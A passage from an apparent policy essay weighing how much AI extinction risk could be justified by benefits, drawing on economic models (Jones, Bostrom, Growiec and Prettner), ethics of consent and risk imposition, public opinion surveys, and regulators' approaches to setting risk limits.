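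With logarithmic utility, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but carry about a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a utility curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction. With a curvature of 3, the risk worth taking is only 2%.

If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% and nobody should switch the AI on, whichever utility function they use. Jones admits that he made up both figures as illustrations, and nobody knows the true chance. With logarithmic utility, doubling it from 1% to 2% reduces the recommended period of use from 40 years to none.

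In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single, immediate chance of extinction when the AI is launched, and calculates the highest chance worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Curvature of utility | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
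|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds surprisingly little to well-being when utility is bounded. At a curvature of 2, it would raise well-being from 6 to 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. In Jones's model, ordinary growth would eventually produce half of that gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. With logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1), people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that a large economic literature uses a curvature above 1.

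On these figures, the prospect of wealth alone could justify a risk of a few per cent. That is below the 10 to 25% Amodei has mentioned, but far above what a nuclear regulator would allow.

### What longer lives are worth

The acceptable risk is much higher in the last two columns of the table. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are in the same units. Extra consumption, such as a tenth car, adds little to an already good life, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way.

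The size of the jump is easy to reproduce. Jones discounts future well-being by 1% a year, and a death rate of 1% a year has the same mathematical effect, so the future shrinks in value by 2% a year in total. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%. The break-even risk from longer life alone is then

1 − 1.5/2 = 25%,

and faster growth adds a little more. The halved death rate is an assumption, however. Jones thinks that an AI able to produce 10% growth would surely find ways to reduce mortality too, but he does not estimate by how much.

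### A limit of one in 100,000

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far stricter result with similar methods. They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable job and takes over the important decisions. In their main case, the curvature is 2, people discount the future by 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. A planner acting for everyone should then build it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about 1 in 100,000.

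They also describe cases in which the planner should not build AI. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, building it would be worthwhile only if extinction came at least 379 years later. If the danger kept growing along with the economy, the planner should never build it.

Jones's limit for infinite consumption at the same curvature is 7.1%, several thousand times higher. The limits differ because of how well off people are at the start. The figures in Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which life in the model is worth nothing. Under a bounded function, anyone that rich already has 99.998% of all possible well-being, and a year of life is worth 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American. With Jones's value of $250,000 per year of life in their formula, the limit rises from 1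 in 100,000 to about 8%, and 379 years becomes about 85.

The strict limit is therefore a poor guide. The "never" is also too strong, since a small enough danger would leave nearly all the benefits intact. The word seems to mean only that the paper's numerical search found no acceptable level of danger.

Another of their results holds up better. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction if the only alternative were to do without the AI. But the same planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance. With Jones's value of life, the planner would still give up about 80%. So even someone who would take the gamble should be willing to give up an enormous amount to make it safer first. This resembles the ALARP rule in British safety law, which requires even a tolerable risk to be reduced if the cost is reasonable.

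### Surgery rather than roulette

Bostrom makes the strongest case for accepting a high risk, and it hardly depends on wealth. He counts the remaining years of life of people alive now. He objects to the comparison critics often make between AI companies and someone playing Russian roulette with the human race, because a roulette player would be safe if he put the gun down, whereas everyone now alive will die anyway, at a rate of about 170,000 people a day. He compares humanity instead to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation, and who may die during surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it.

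Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A superintelligent AI that cured ageing might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years. If p is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

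Bostrom's 97% figure marks the point where launching immediately is no better than never launching. Patients seldom have to choose between immediate surgery and none, because surgeons improve and most operations can wait a while. Bostrom does not propose launching at 97%, and he warns that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

### How long to wait

For people now alive, the benefit of waiting is a safer launch and the cost is that some of them will die in the meantime. Suppose that a year's wait would lower the risk of a fatal launch from p to p − d, and that a share m of people die each year. If developers launch now, a share 1 − p of today's people survive to enjoy the benefits. If they wait a year, the share is (1 − m)(1 − p + d). Waiting is better when the second number is larger, which happens when

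d > m(1 − p), approximately.

About 0.8% of people die each year. If the present risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers that risk by more than 0.8% × 0.8 = 0.64 percentage points.

Suppose that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level every year. Waiting the first year lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, which saves about 160 million lives on average in a world of 8 billion. During that year 64 million people die, but an immediate launch would have killed a fifth of them on average, so the net loss from waiting is about 51 million lives, and waiting is clearly better. Each further year brings a smaller reduction, and after ten years the risk is about 7%. Another year would then lower it by 0.70 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.74 needed to justify the wait, so launching is better.

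Taking a 20% risk of catastrophe can be better than never building the system and still be worse than launching it later. Anyone who uses the benefits to justify a launch therefore also has to explain why it shouldn't wait.

Bostrom does a fuller version of this calculation and mostly finds shorter waits. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. With a 50% risk it is about nine years, and with a 1% risk he would launch at once unless safety research were extraordinarily fast. These waits are short partly because he assumes a constant death rate. For people to have an average of 40 years left, that rate must be 2.5% a year. The real rate is about a third of that, because most deaths come late in life. Using 0.8% in his formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. The true answer is somewhat lower, since the people alive today will die at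 a higher rate as they age.

Bostrom also argues that developers should build a superintelligent system quickly, then do most of their waiting before they deploy it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Once the system exists, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with safety work, so the risk may fall very quickly for a few months. This approach depends on developers being able to contain the system while they study it. They must also be willing to pause, which may be hard when rivals would go ahead.

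Models of this kind can be fragile. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that adds pauses to Jones's model, carries a correction from August 2025, made after its author found an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote in 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, that his own "might be as high as 0.02", a figure he reached by introspection. That 2% covers the whole enterprise, so a developer could not take another 2% risk with each new model.

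Aaronson first defined the 2% as the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge. Häggström presents it as a risk accepted in exchange for rescue from other dangers, an argument that Aaronson makes separately. Aaronson had been pessimistic about war, climate change and the survival of democracy long before modern AI, and he wanted to see whether AI could help. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going on "with extreme caution". He may have changed his mind since. In a later post on a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, he wrote that they had seen further ahead than he had and that "the least I can do is update".

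The argument that AI could reduce other dangers deserves more attention than the number, because it appeals even to people who care only about the survival of humanity. To justify a 2% risk, AI would have to reduce other risks by at least two percentage points. Growiec and Prettner report two estimates that can be used to check this roughly. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with 10 percentage points from AI and nearly 7 from everything else. In February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the total at 9%, with about 8 points from AI and 1 from everything else. An AI that removed every other danger could therefore justify a risk of almost 7% over that period on Ord's figures, but only about 1% on the Metaculus figures, which is less than the 2% in question.

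On both estimates, AI is more dangerous than all the things it might protect people from. AI might also make some of those dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. And if AI will be safer in ten years, the benefit of not waiting is only the protection it would give during those ten years.

### Future generations

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive. In a footnote, he says that p, the chance that a launch kills everyone, could equally stand for the share of people it is expected to kill. Under his arithmetic, a launch certain to kill one person in five is therefore exactly as good as one with a 20% chance of killing everyone. Jones also treats the two as equivalent, but concedes that many people would not.

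There is good reason to think extinction is worse than a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity. The survivors of such a disaster could mourn, rebuild and have children, but extinction would mean the loss of all later generations too. None of the accidents that safety regulators plan for would kill everyone.

If later generations count, the delay calculation depends on humanity's survival, which deaths from old age during the wait do not threaten. The formula is the same, except that m becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, roughly 0.1% based on Ord's figures. With a present AI risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than 0.08 percentage points a year, an eighth of the reduction needed when only existing people count.

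Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) bases its deployment rule on a comparison of the speed of safety progress with the danger from other sources. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could still be a rational gamble for humanity. Concern for the future therefore supports a much longer wait, but not a permanent ban.

Bostrom says he has left this perspective for later work, and he cites his own 2003 paper, in which even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks this is not enough, and worries that policymakers will act on only the half of the analysis that Bostrom published. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He believes many of them care about their descendants and would think it mad to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect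 of living to 1,000.

Häggström had earlier called considering future generations an impractical detour, because an AI that might kill everyone alive by 2030 is alarming enough without them. But Bostrom's paper shows that leaving them out makes the case for waiting much weaker, because a fairly high risk of death can be worth taking for existing people.

Jones has a result that seems to point the other way. When people barely discount the future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings no gain in lifespan, but rises above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because all the later generations would live longer too. In his simpler example, a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, so someone who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it. This holds only if the alternative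 is that nobody ever gets the longer lives. If humanity can have them 30 years later at a much lower risk, almost every future person still benefits, so there is no reason to accept a 50% chance of extinction to have them now.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A developer can postpone a launch and still go ahead later, but cannot undo the launch of a fatal system, so information gained before launch is very valuable. Suppose a particular design has a 1 in 5 chance of being fatal, and a year of tests would expose half of all fatal designs. Launching now carries a 20% chance of extinction. Testing first, and abandoning any design that fails, cuts this to 10%. That reduction of ten percentage points is about 15 times what is needed to justify a year's wait, even if only existing people count.

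Bostrom accepts this logic. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best plan changes from launching on a fixed date to launching early if a system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. He notes that tests are of little use unless the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Delay can also do irreversible harm, since a later cure can't help someone who dies of cancer during a pause. Bostrom also fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that every generation of leaders would prefer to put off the launch a little longer because they are neither very old nor very ill. These harms are serious, but they differ in kind from extinction because later generations could lift a ban that had gone on too long.

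### Safer ways to get the benefits

All the high figures so far compare a dangerous AI with a world that gets few or none of its benefits. The acceptable risk falls if less dangerous systems can provide some of those benefits. Suppose that specialised medical AI, with no prospect of taking over the world, could halve the death rate on its own. In Jones's model, the additional risk worth taking for a superintelligent system would then fall from 29% to about 4%, because the only remaining gain would be faster growth.

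Bostrom similarly argues that if doctors learned within five years to slow age-related decline by 90%, people could wait 50 years for superintelligence with a smaller risk of death than they now face in ten years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still decades away, because otherwise medicine may have too little time to achieve it first.

Explosive growth may be harder to achieve safely. Growiec and Prettner argue that it requires people to hand over the main decisions to AI, because human decision-makers would be too slow. Without that step, they expect growth to rise only moderately. But if utility is bounded, people would lose little by forgoing the explosion. With a utility curvature of 2, Jones calculates that people would accept a 4.9% risk for growth of 10% a year and a 7.1% risk for infinite consumption, so moving from fast growth to unlimited wealth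 would justify only about two more percentage points of risk.

It is difficult to tell in advance which systems are less dangerous. A model that is good enough at biology to cure diseases may also be good enough to help someone create one. The argument works best for systems with narrow abilities and weakens as the safer option comes to resemble the dangerous one.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

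Häggström's doubt about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses usually counts against arguments for stopping AI. If there could be 10¹⁶ future people, multiplying this way assigns 10 million expected deaths to even a seemingly harmless chatbot with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction.

The same method can just as easily justify releasing the chatbot. If the chatbot also had a two-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, it would save 20 million lives on average and be well worth having. The verdict depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either. Bostrom claimed in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Häggström has long been uneasy about politicians taking this claim literally. It could justify enormous spending on safety, but also a reckless project whose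 backers said it might slightly reduce some other danger.

Bostrom's case for superintelligence has a mild form of the same problem. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a successful AI would cure ageing, and that otherwise people would live as long as they do now. Life expectancy after a successful launch would then be

0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years,

and people who cared only about life expectancy should accept a 25% chance of immediate death to get it. Few would. Bostrom himself observes that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He tries a version in which extra years count for less and less, and it lengthens most of the waits, though usually not by much.

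The extreme case Jones considers is infinite consumption. With logarithmic utility, a 1% chance of it would justify accepting a 99% chance of extinction. A bounded utility function avoids this result by limiting how good any outcome can be. Someone who adopts one to resist extravagant promises about AI should be equally wary of arguments that rest on trillions of imagined future lives.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

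The table below shows how far the best launch date moves when a single assumption changes. In every row, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The first two rows are Bostrom's own results, the next two come from his formula, and the last comes from the rule for humanity's survival.

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic case: 2.5% of people die each year, and success brings 1,400 more years of life | 8 months | 19% |
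| The same, but people discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 15% |
| 0.8% of people die each year | 11 years | 6% |
| Success brings 60 more years of life instead of 1,400 | 11 years | 6% |
| The aim is humanity's survival, and other dangers amount to 0.1% a year | 29 years | 1% |

The speed of safety research matters even more. If the risk fell by only 1% of its current level each year, an immediate launch would be best in every row except the last, where the wait would grow to almost 80 years. Someone who expects little from safety research therefore has a reason to hurry if they care only about people now alive, but a reason to wait for most of a century if they care mainly about humanity's survival.

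The shape of the utility function makes a large difference in Jones's first model, but it matters less once AI can lengthen lives. With 10% growth, his limits on acceptable risk range from 1.9% to 35%, depending on that shape. If AI also halves the death rate, they range from 27% to 57%. The main disputes are therefore about medicine and whose lives count, and economists have no special authority on either.

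None of these calculations supports a limit as low as the ones regulators use. Even in the last row, the launch goes ahead at a 1% risk, which is a hundred times the yearly risk of death that Britain's HSE considers intolerable for a member of the public. Anyone who holds the strong version of the principle, that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits, has to reject this kind of calculation, while those who hold the weak version can accept it and demand evidence for its inputs. A developer who wants to justify a risk of several per cent by its benefits would have to show that its system is likely to lengthen lives greatly, that safer systems could not do much of the same work, and that another year of research would barely reduce the danger.

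## Who is exposed and who has agreed

Adding up everyone's gains and losses leaves out who benefits, who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. A technology can therefore do more good than harm in total and still wrong the people it endangers. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much agreement matters.

### Reading acceptance from behaviour

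Starr assumed that accident records reveal how much risk people will accept, and that these preferences last long enough to guide decisions about new technologies. He estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars per person for a range of activities. He then compared activities that people choose with those they can hardly avoid, which he took to include electric power and natural hazards.

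Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list Starr's main results. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. They seemed to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of dying from disease. The risk they accepted also rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so they might accept eight times the risk from an activity that was twice as beneficial.

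The last result would help AI developers a good deal, because a tenfold increase in benefit would cancel the whole difference (10³ = 1,000) between a risk people choose and one imposed on them.

Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's data and did not reproduce the third-power rule. Part of the evidence for it was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But a miner would earn something even in a perfectly safe mine, and once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, risk rose only in proportion to the extra pay. They found a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities in general and about six for involuntary ones, though the second figure was based on just three data points. The two fitted lines cross, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risk depends on the level of benefit, and Otway and Cohen considered any fixed ratio speculative.

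The estimates of benefit were also shaky. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much poorer the country would be without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an estimate based on the industry's output would be $100 at most. If acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit, that tenfold difference alone would change it a thousandfold.

They still thought that people accept more risk when they can control or avoid it. Regulators agree, though the risk they allow ranges from ten times the limit for the public, for British workers, to about 3,700 times, for American astronauts.

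Starr's method has a further problem with AI, because behaviour reveals little about whether people accept a risk that nobody can avoid. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 46% of American adults use AI tools at least weekly. That suggests they find the tools useful, but not that they accept a chance of catastrophe, because giving up the tools would not protect them from it. Among the adults who objected to building expert-level AI under current conditions, 30% had never used an AI tool, and they face the same risk as everyone else.

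### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people instead. The 76 participants in their study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and members' husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the design in *What makes risk acceptable?* and repeated it in 2013 with 83 Americans recruited online.

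Some participants rated the benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, and others rated the risk of death. Everyone then judged whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor. "Acceptable" meant that more safety would not be worth its cost. They also rated each risk on nine scales, including how voluntary it was, how well science understood it and how many people it could kill at once.

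In 1978, participants saw little systematic relationship between the current risks of these activities and their benefits, and they generally considered the risks too high. This undermined Starr's approach, because accident records would then show the risks people put up with, perhaps for lack of information or alternatives, rather than the risks they accept. In the 2013 version, participants wanted motor vehicles to be roughly five to eight times safer, although most Americans travel in them. They would have tolerated slightly more risk from commercial flights.

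Fischhoff and his colleagues confirmed part of Starr's view. When participants adjusted each risk to the level they considered acceptable, they allowed more risk for more beneficial activities. The trade-off also depended on two groups of characteristics, dread (which covered catastrophic and fatal risks that people fear on a gut level) and unfamiliarity. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that by 2013 dread had become more influential and more closely tied to whether a risk was involuntary or uncontrollable. An AI catastrophe would rate high on nearly all of these characteristics, so people would probably demand a larger benefit to accept that risk than to accept a familiar one of the same size. However, both samples were small, and average opinion doesn't determine whether someone may impose a risk on a person who disagrees.

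### A right not to be put at risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only available repairman, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager releases the gas, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are

1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10,

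so anyone who simply minimises deaths must send in the repairman. Hansson argues that a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to place nearly all the danger on one man. He makes a similar point about a polluting factory that is worth more to the Swedish economy than the damage it does to health. The neighbours suffer all of the damage and get a much smaller share of the money.

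One defence of adding up totals is that good and bad luck even out over many decisions. This works for seat belts, because a rule that lowers expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year will actually save about 100 people a year. Hansson replies that some losses, such as a nuclear war, are too large for any number of other decisions to balance. The same is true of human extinction.

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right gives way when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving is a plausible example, since each driver endangers the others and gains the freedom to travel. The factory's neighbours would need a comparable bargain, perhaps a fair share of its income. Because the test applies to each person separately, no amount of profit for shareholders can make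 up for a bad bargain for the neighbours.

An absolute right against being put at risk would forbid almost everything. Steigleder notes in *Risk and Rights* that people in a technological society constantly create risks for one another. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two other ways around this difficulty. One is a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could supply such a threshold, since in the tradition he had in mind even stealing a pin violates someone's rights. The other is a duty to compensate people for infringing their rights. After an extinction there would be nobody to pay or be paid, so a developer would have to compensate people for the risk beforehand.

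### The problem of the veto

In medicine, the usual answer to such questions is informed consent. Häggström describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas an AI company that releases a dangerous model has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives it may endanger.

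But it could hardly ask them all. If everyone on Earth had a veto and only one person in a million used it, there would be 8,000 refusals, and one would be enough to stop the project. The same rule would let any resident of a town ban cars from it, and Hansson warns of "a society of stalemates". Yet he also holds that a weaker procedure is not informed consent, because it does not let individuals opt out. Häggström accepts both points and concludes that the medical standard does not suit large engineering projects, but that AI companies still need democratic consent.

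If AI could cure a fatal disease, a patient with that disease might also veto a pause. Launching and pausing differ because a developer who launches creates a new danger, while a pause leaves the patient with an illness the developer did not cause. Even so, a patient who dies during a pause has a serious complaint, and a rule that requires unanimity cannot resolve it.

A developer might argue instead that people would agree if they understood the choice. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Hansson objects that equally well-informed people have different attitudes to risk and would not settle on the same rule. Aaronson, for example, would accept a 2% chance of extinction that many others would reject.

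### Elections, regulators and public deliberation

Genetic engineering raised the question of collective consent in the 1970s. According to a statement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), procedures that satisfied laboratory staff would be enough if they were the only people at risk, but the public had to decide whether to proceed if it was at risk. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had tried something like this in 1976, when its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied them. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

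Häggström's preferred method is an election in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed. In August 2025 he saw neither condition being met. Such an election may be hard to bring about, because the risk of extinction does little to mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, well behind those about jobs and children. An election in one country also gives people in other countries no say, and about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States.

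Regulators can study the evidence in more detail than voters can, and many Americans seem willing to let them decide. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, the top choices were scientific organisations and national regulators. AI companies came fourth. But a regulator acts for the public only if it has a public mandate. If the law does not specify how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, officials have to decide that themselves, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it interprets "adequate protection".

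Deliberation like Cambridge's gives ordinary people time to learn and to question experts, but the board represented only one city. The most defensible substitute for individual consent would have citizens deliberate, legislatures set a limit on risk, regulators enforce it, and governments agree on it internationally. Even then, a majority could vote to endanger a minority for its own benefit, so Hansson's test would still be needed.

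In October 2025 a group of public figures, including Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that they want it to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely, and "strong public buy-in". They do not say how anyone would measure buy-in, but surveys give some idea of how far away it is.

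### What people say they would accept

Few surveys include a question about a specific probability of catastrophe. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), the psychologist Noetel describes an Australian survey that does. American surveys have mostly covered whether development should wait for safety. They include the poll behind the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a 2025 Gallup poll, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

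| Survey | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetel | 933 Australians, 2025 | Would you accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life? | Half would not |
| Noetel | The same | Would you support a ten-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once it is proven safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
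| Gallup | US adults, nationally representative | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or put speed first? | 80% keep the rules; 9% speed; 11% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Forced choices between policies, most of them paired with their strongest objections | Mandatory safety standards beat every alternative |

The Australian answers are far more cautious than Bostrom's arithmetic, under which 20 more years of life would justify a risk of up to 33%. Half of the respondents refused even a 1% risk. The respondents also supported delay. If developers launch now at a 5% risk of killing everyone, 95% of the people alive today can expect to survive and benefit. If developers wait ten years, about 8% of people die in the meantime, and only about 92% can expect to benefit even at the lower risk, so someone who counted only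 those lives would launch now. The respondents may have cared about later generations, doubted the promised benefits, or simply not thought in these terms.

About half of the 64% who oppose building superhuman AI now would allow it after proof of safety, but the poll did not specify what would count as proof or how much risk could remain. Respondents tended to support whatever regulation the pollsters offered. The three most popular approaches were heavy regulation, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals and regulation like that of software, although drugs need approval before sale and most software does not.

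The sponsor also matters, because the Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. Before answering, its respondents read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks and that it could bring enormous benefits. In the same month, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits. The two results are compatible, since a person can expect benefits and still want proof of safety first. The AI Policy Institute made respondents choose between options, which makes it harder to agree with everything, but it drew them from opt-in online panels.

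None of these surveys can establish consent. Their respondents gave up nothing by choosing caution, and many people find it hard to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. People may also approve of AI because they believthere is no danger. In October 2025 Roy Morgan, a polling company, asked 1,413 Australians whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 75% said no. If people in that group welcome AI, that does not mean they have accepted a risk of extinction. The surveys are still evidence against a developer's claim that the public has already agreed, at least in the two countries they cover.

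### Whether everyone stands to gain

Supporters of rapid development can reply that AI passes Hansson's test. Everyone faces the same risk of extinction, including the developers and their families, and everyone could benefit from cures and longer lives. On this view, the exposure works to each person's advantage even if nobody asked them.

Whether it does depends partly on a person's age. Suppose a launch has a 25% chance of killing everyone, the top of Amodei's range, and success adds 20 years to every life. If developers wait ten years and the risk falls by 10% each year, it drops to about 9%. In the table, each person lives exactly the expected number of years.

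| Person | Years left without AI | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 10 | 70 | 67.5 | 83 |
| Person with average time left | 40 | 45 | 56 |
| Person of 80 | 8 | 21 | 8 |

An immediate launch adds five years to the average person's expected life but takes two and a half years from the child's, and the child is too young to vote or consent. Waiting is better for the child and for the average person, but the 80-year-old dies before the benefits arrive. The interests of the generations therefore conflict, which the average doesn't show. At a 5% risk, all three would gain from an immediate launch compared with never launching, so the reply becomes much stronger as the risk falls.

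These figures also assume that everyone receives the benefits. One expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* expects the companies that build AI to be best placed to capture them. Polls also show that many of the people exposed do not see the exchange as a good one. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier, and only 7% expect it to increase them. In the Roy Morgan poll, 61% of Australians said that AI creates more problems than it solves for them personally. These opinions are poor evidence of who will eventually gain, since a cheap cure could reach people who never wanted AI.

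The comparison with driving is also weak. Drivers impose similar risks on one another and follow rules that their legislatures can change. A few AI companies put billions of people at risk, most of whom have no comparable power over the companies. Before they launch, while the public can still bargain over the terms, developers could make the exchange fairer by committing to share the gains. They would also have to show that a slower launch would not be a better deal for the people they endanger.

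## Choosing a limit for frontier AI

A legislature that wanted to limit catastrophic AI risk on the public's behalf would first have to specify which harm the limit covers, over what period and from whose models. Without those details, a figure such as "one in a million" means little. Koessler and colleagues looked for general guidance on setting such limits, found none they thought good, and built a framework from what regulators do in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries. Under this framework, which includes no recommended number, a regulator decides which harms the limit covers before deciding how much risk to allow.

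### Which harms to count

A regulator can set one limit for all deaths or separate limits for different causes, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks on power grids. Narrower limits have to be stricter, because each covers a smaller part of the total risk. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million on the danger from explosive debris, toxic releases and blast waves. In 2016 the FAA replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the sum of the old ones. If an AI regulator kept adding categories of attack without tightening the limit for each, the total risk it allowed would grow with every category.

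The limit also needs to specify a time period and a geographic area. A twelve-month period would suit a company's planning cycle, but a terrorist group might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, and any resulting deaths would then fall outside the limit. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on people who live near the plant, but frontier models are available across the world, so Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may have to cover harm anywhere.

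The regulator must also decide when a model counts as the cause of a harm. Under a common legal test, the but-for test, it does if the harm would not have happened without it. That test alone would make developers responsible for very many remote effects, so the regulator might count only direct ones. Deaths from an attack that a model helped to plan would then count, but harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI would not. The test can also leave no developer responsible. If models from three companies took part in a takeover that any two of them could have carried out, none of the three would be a but-for cause.

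### Benefits, costs and uncertainty

HSE treats a risk in its top band as unacceptable whatever the benefits, which seems to leave no room for weighing the two. Koessler and colleagues resolve this by proposing that regulators should consider benefits when setting the limit, and greater benefits can justify a higher one. A company that later compares its risk with the limit cannot appeal to the benefits again. This gives the weak version of the principle a workable procedure, though its reliability depends on the forecast of benefits used to set the limit.

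Few regulators have made that forecast systematically, but shipping regulators have. They used company revenues to measure how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. The method would work badly for AI because revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

A regulator can allow for the cost of safety by setting a looser limit where safeguards are expensive. It can instead keep the limit fixed and apply the ALARP rule to risks below it, so that cost affects only how far below the limit a company must reduce its risk. A fixed limit is better suited to catastrophic risk, because a limit that varied with cost would be loosest for the technologies that are hardest to make safe.

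Uncertainty can lead a regulator to block a safe model or allow a dangerous one. The more it fears the second mistake, the stricter the limit should be, and Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for irreversible harms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can compare the limit with its average risk estimate or, more strictly, with the upper end of its range of uncertainty. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a model whose estimated risk is 1 in 50,000 but might be as high as 1 in 2,000 passes on the average and fails on the upper end. Raman and colleagues would then want more testing to narrow the range.

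### Deciding directly or through capabilities

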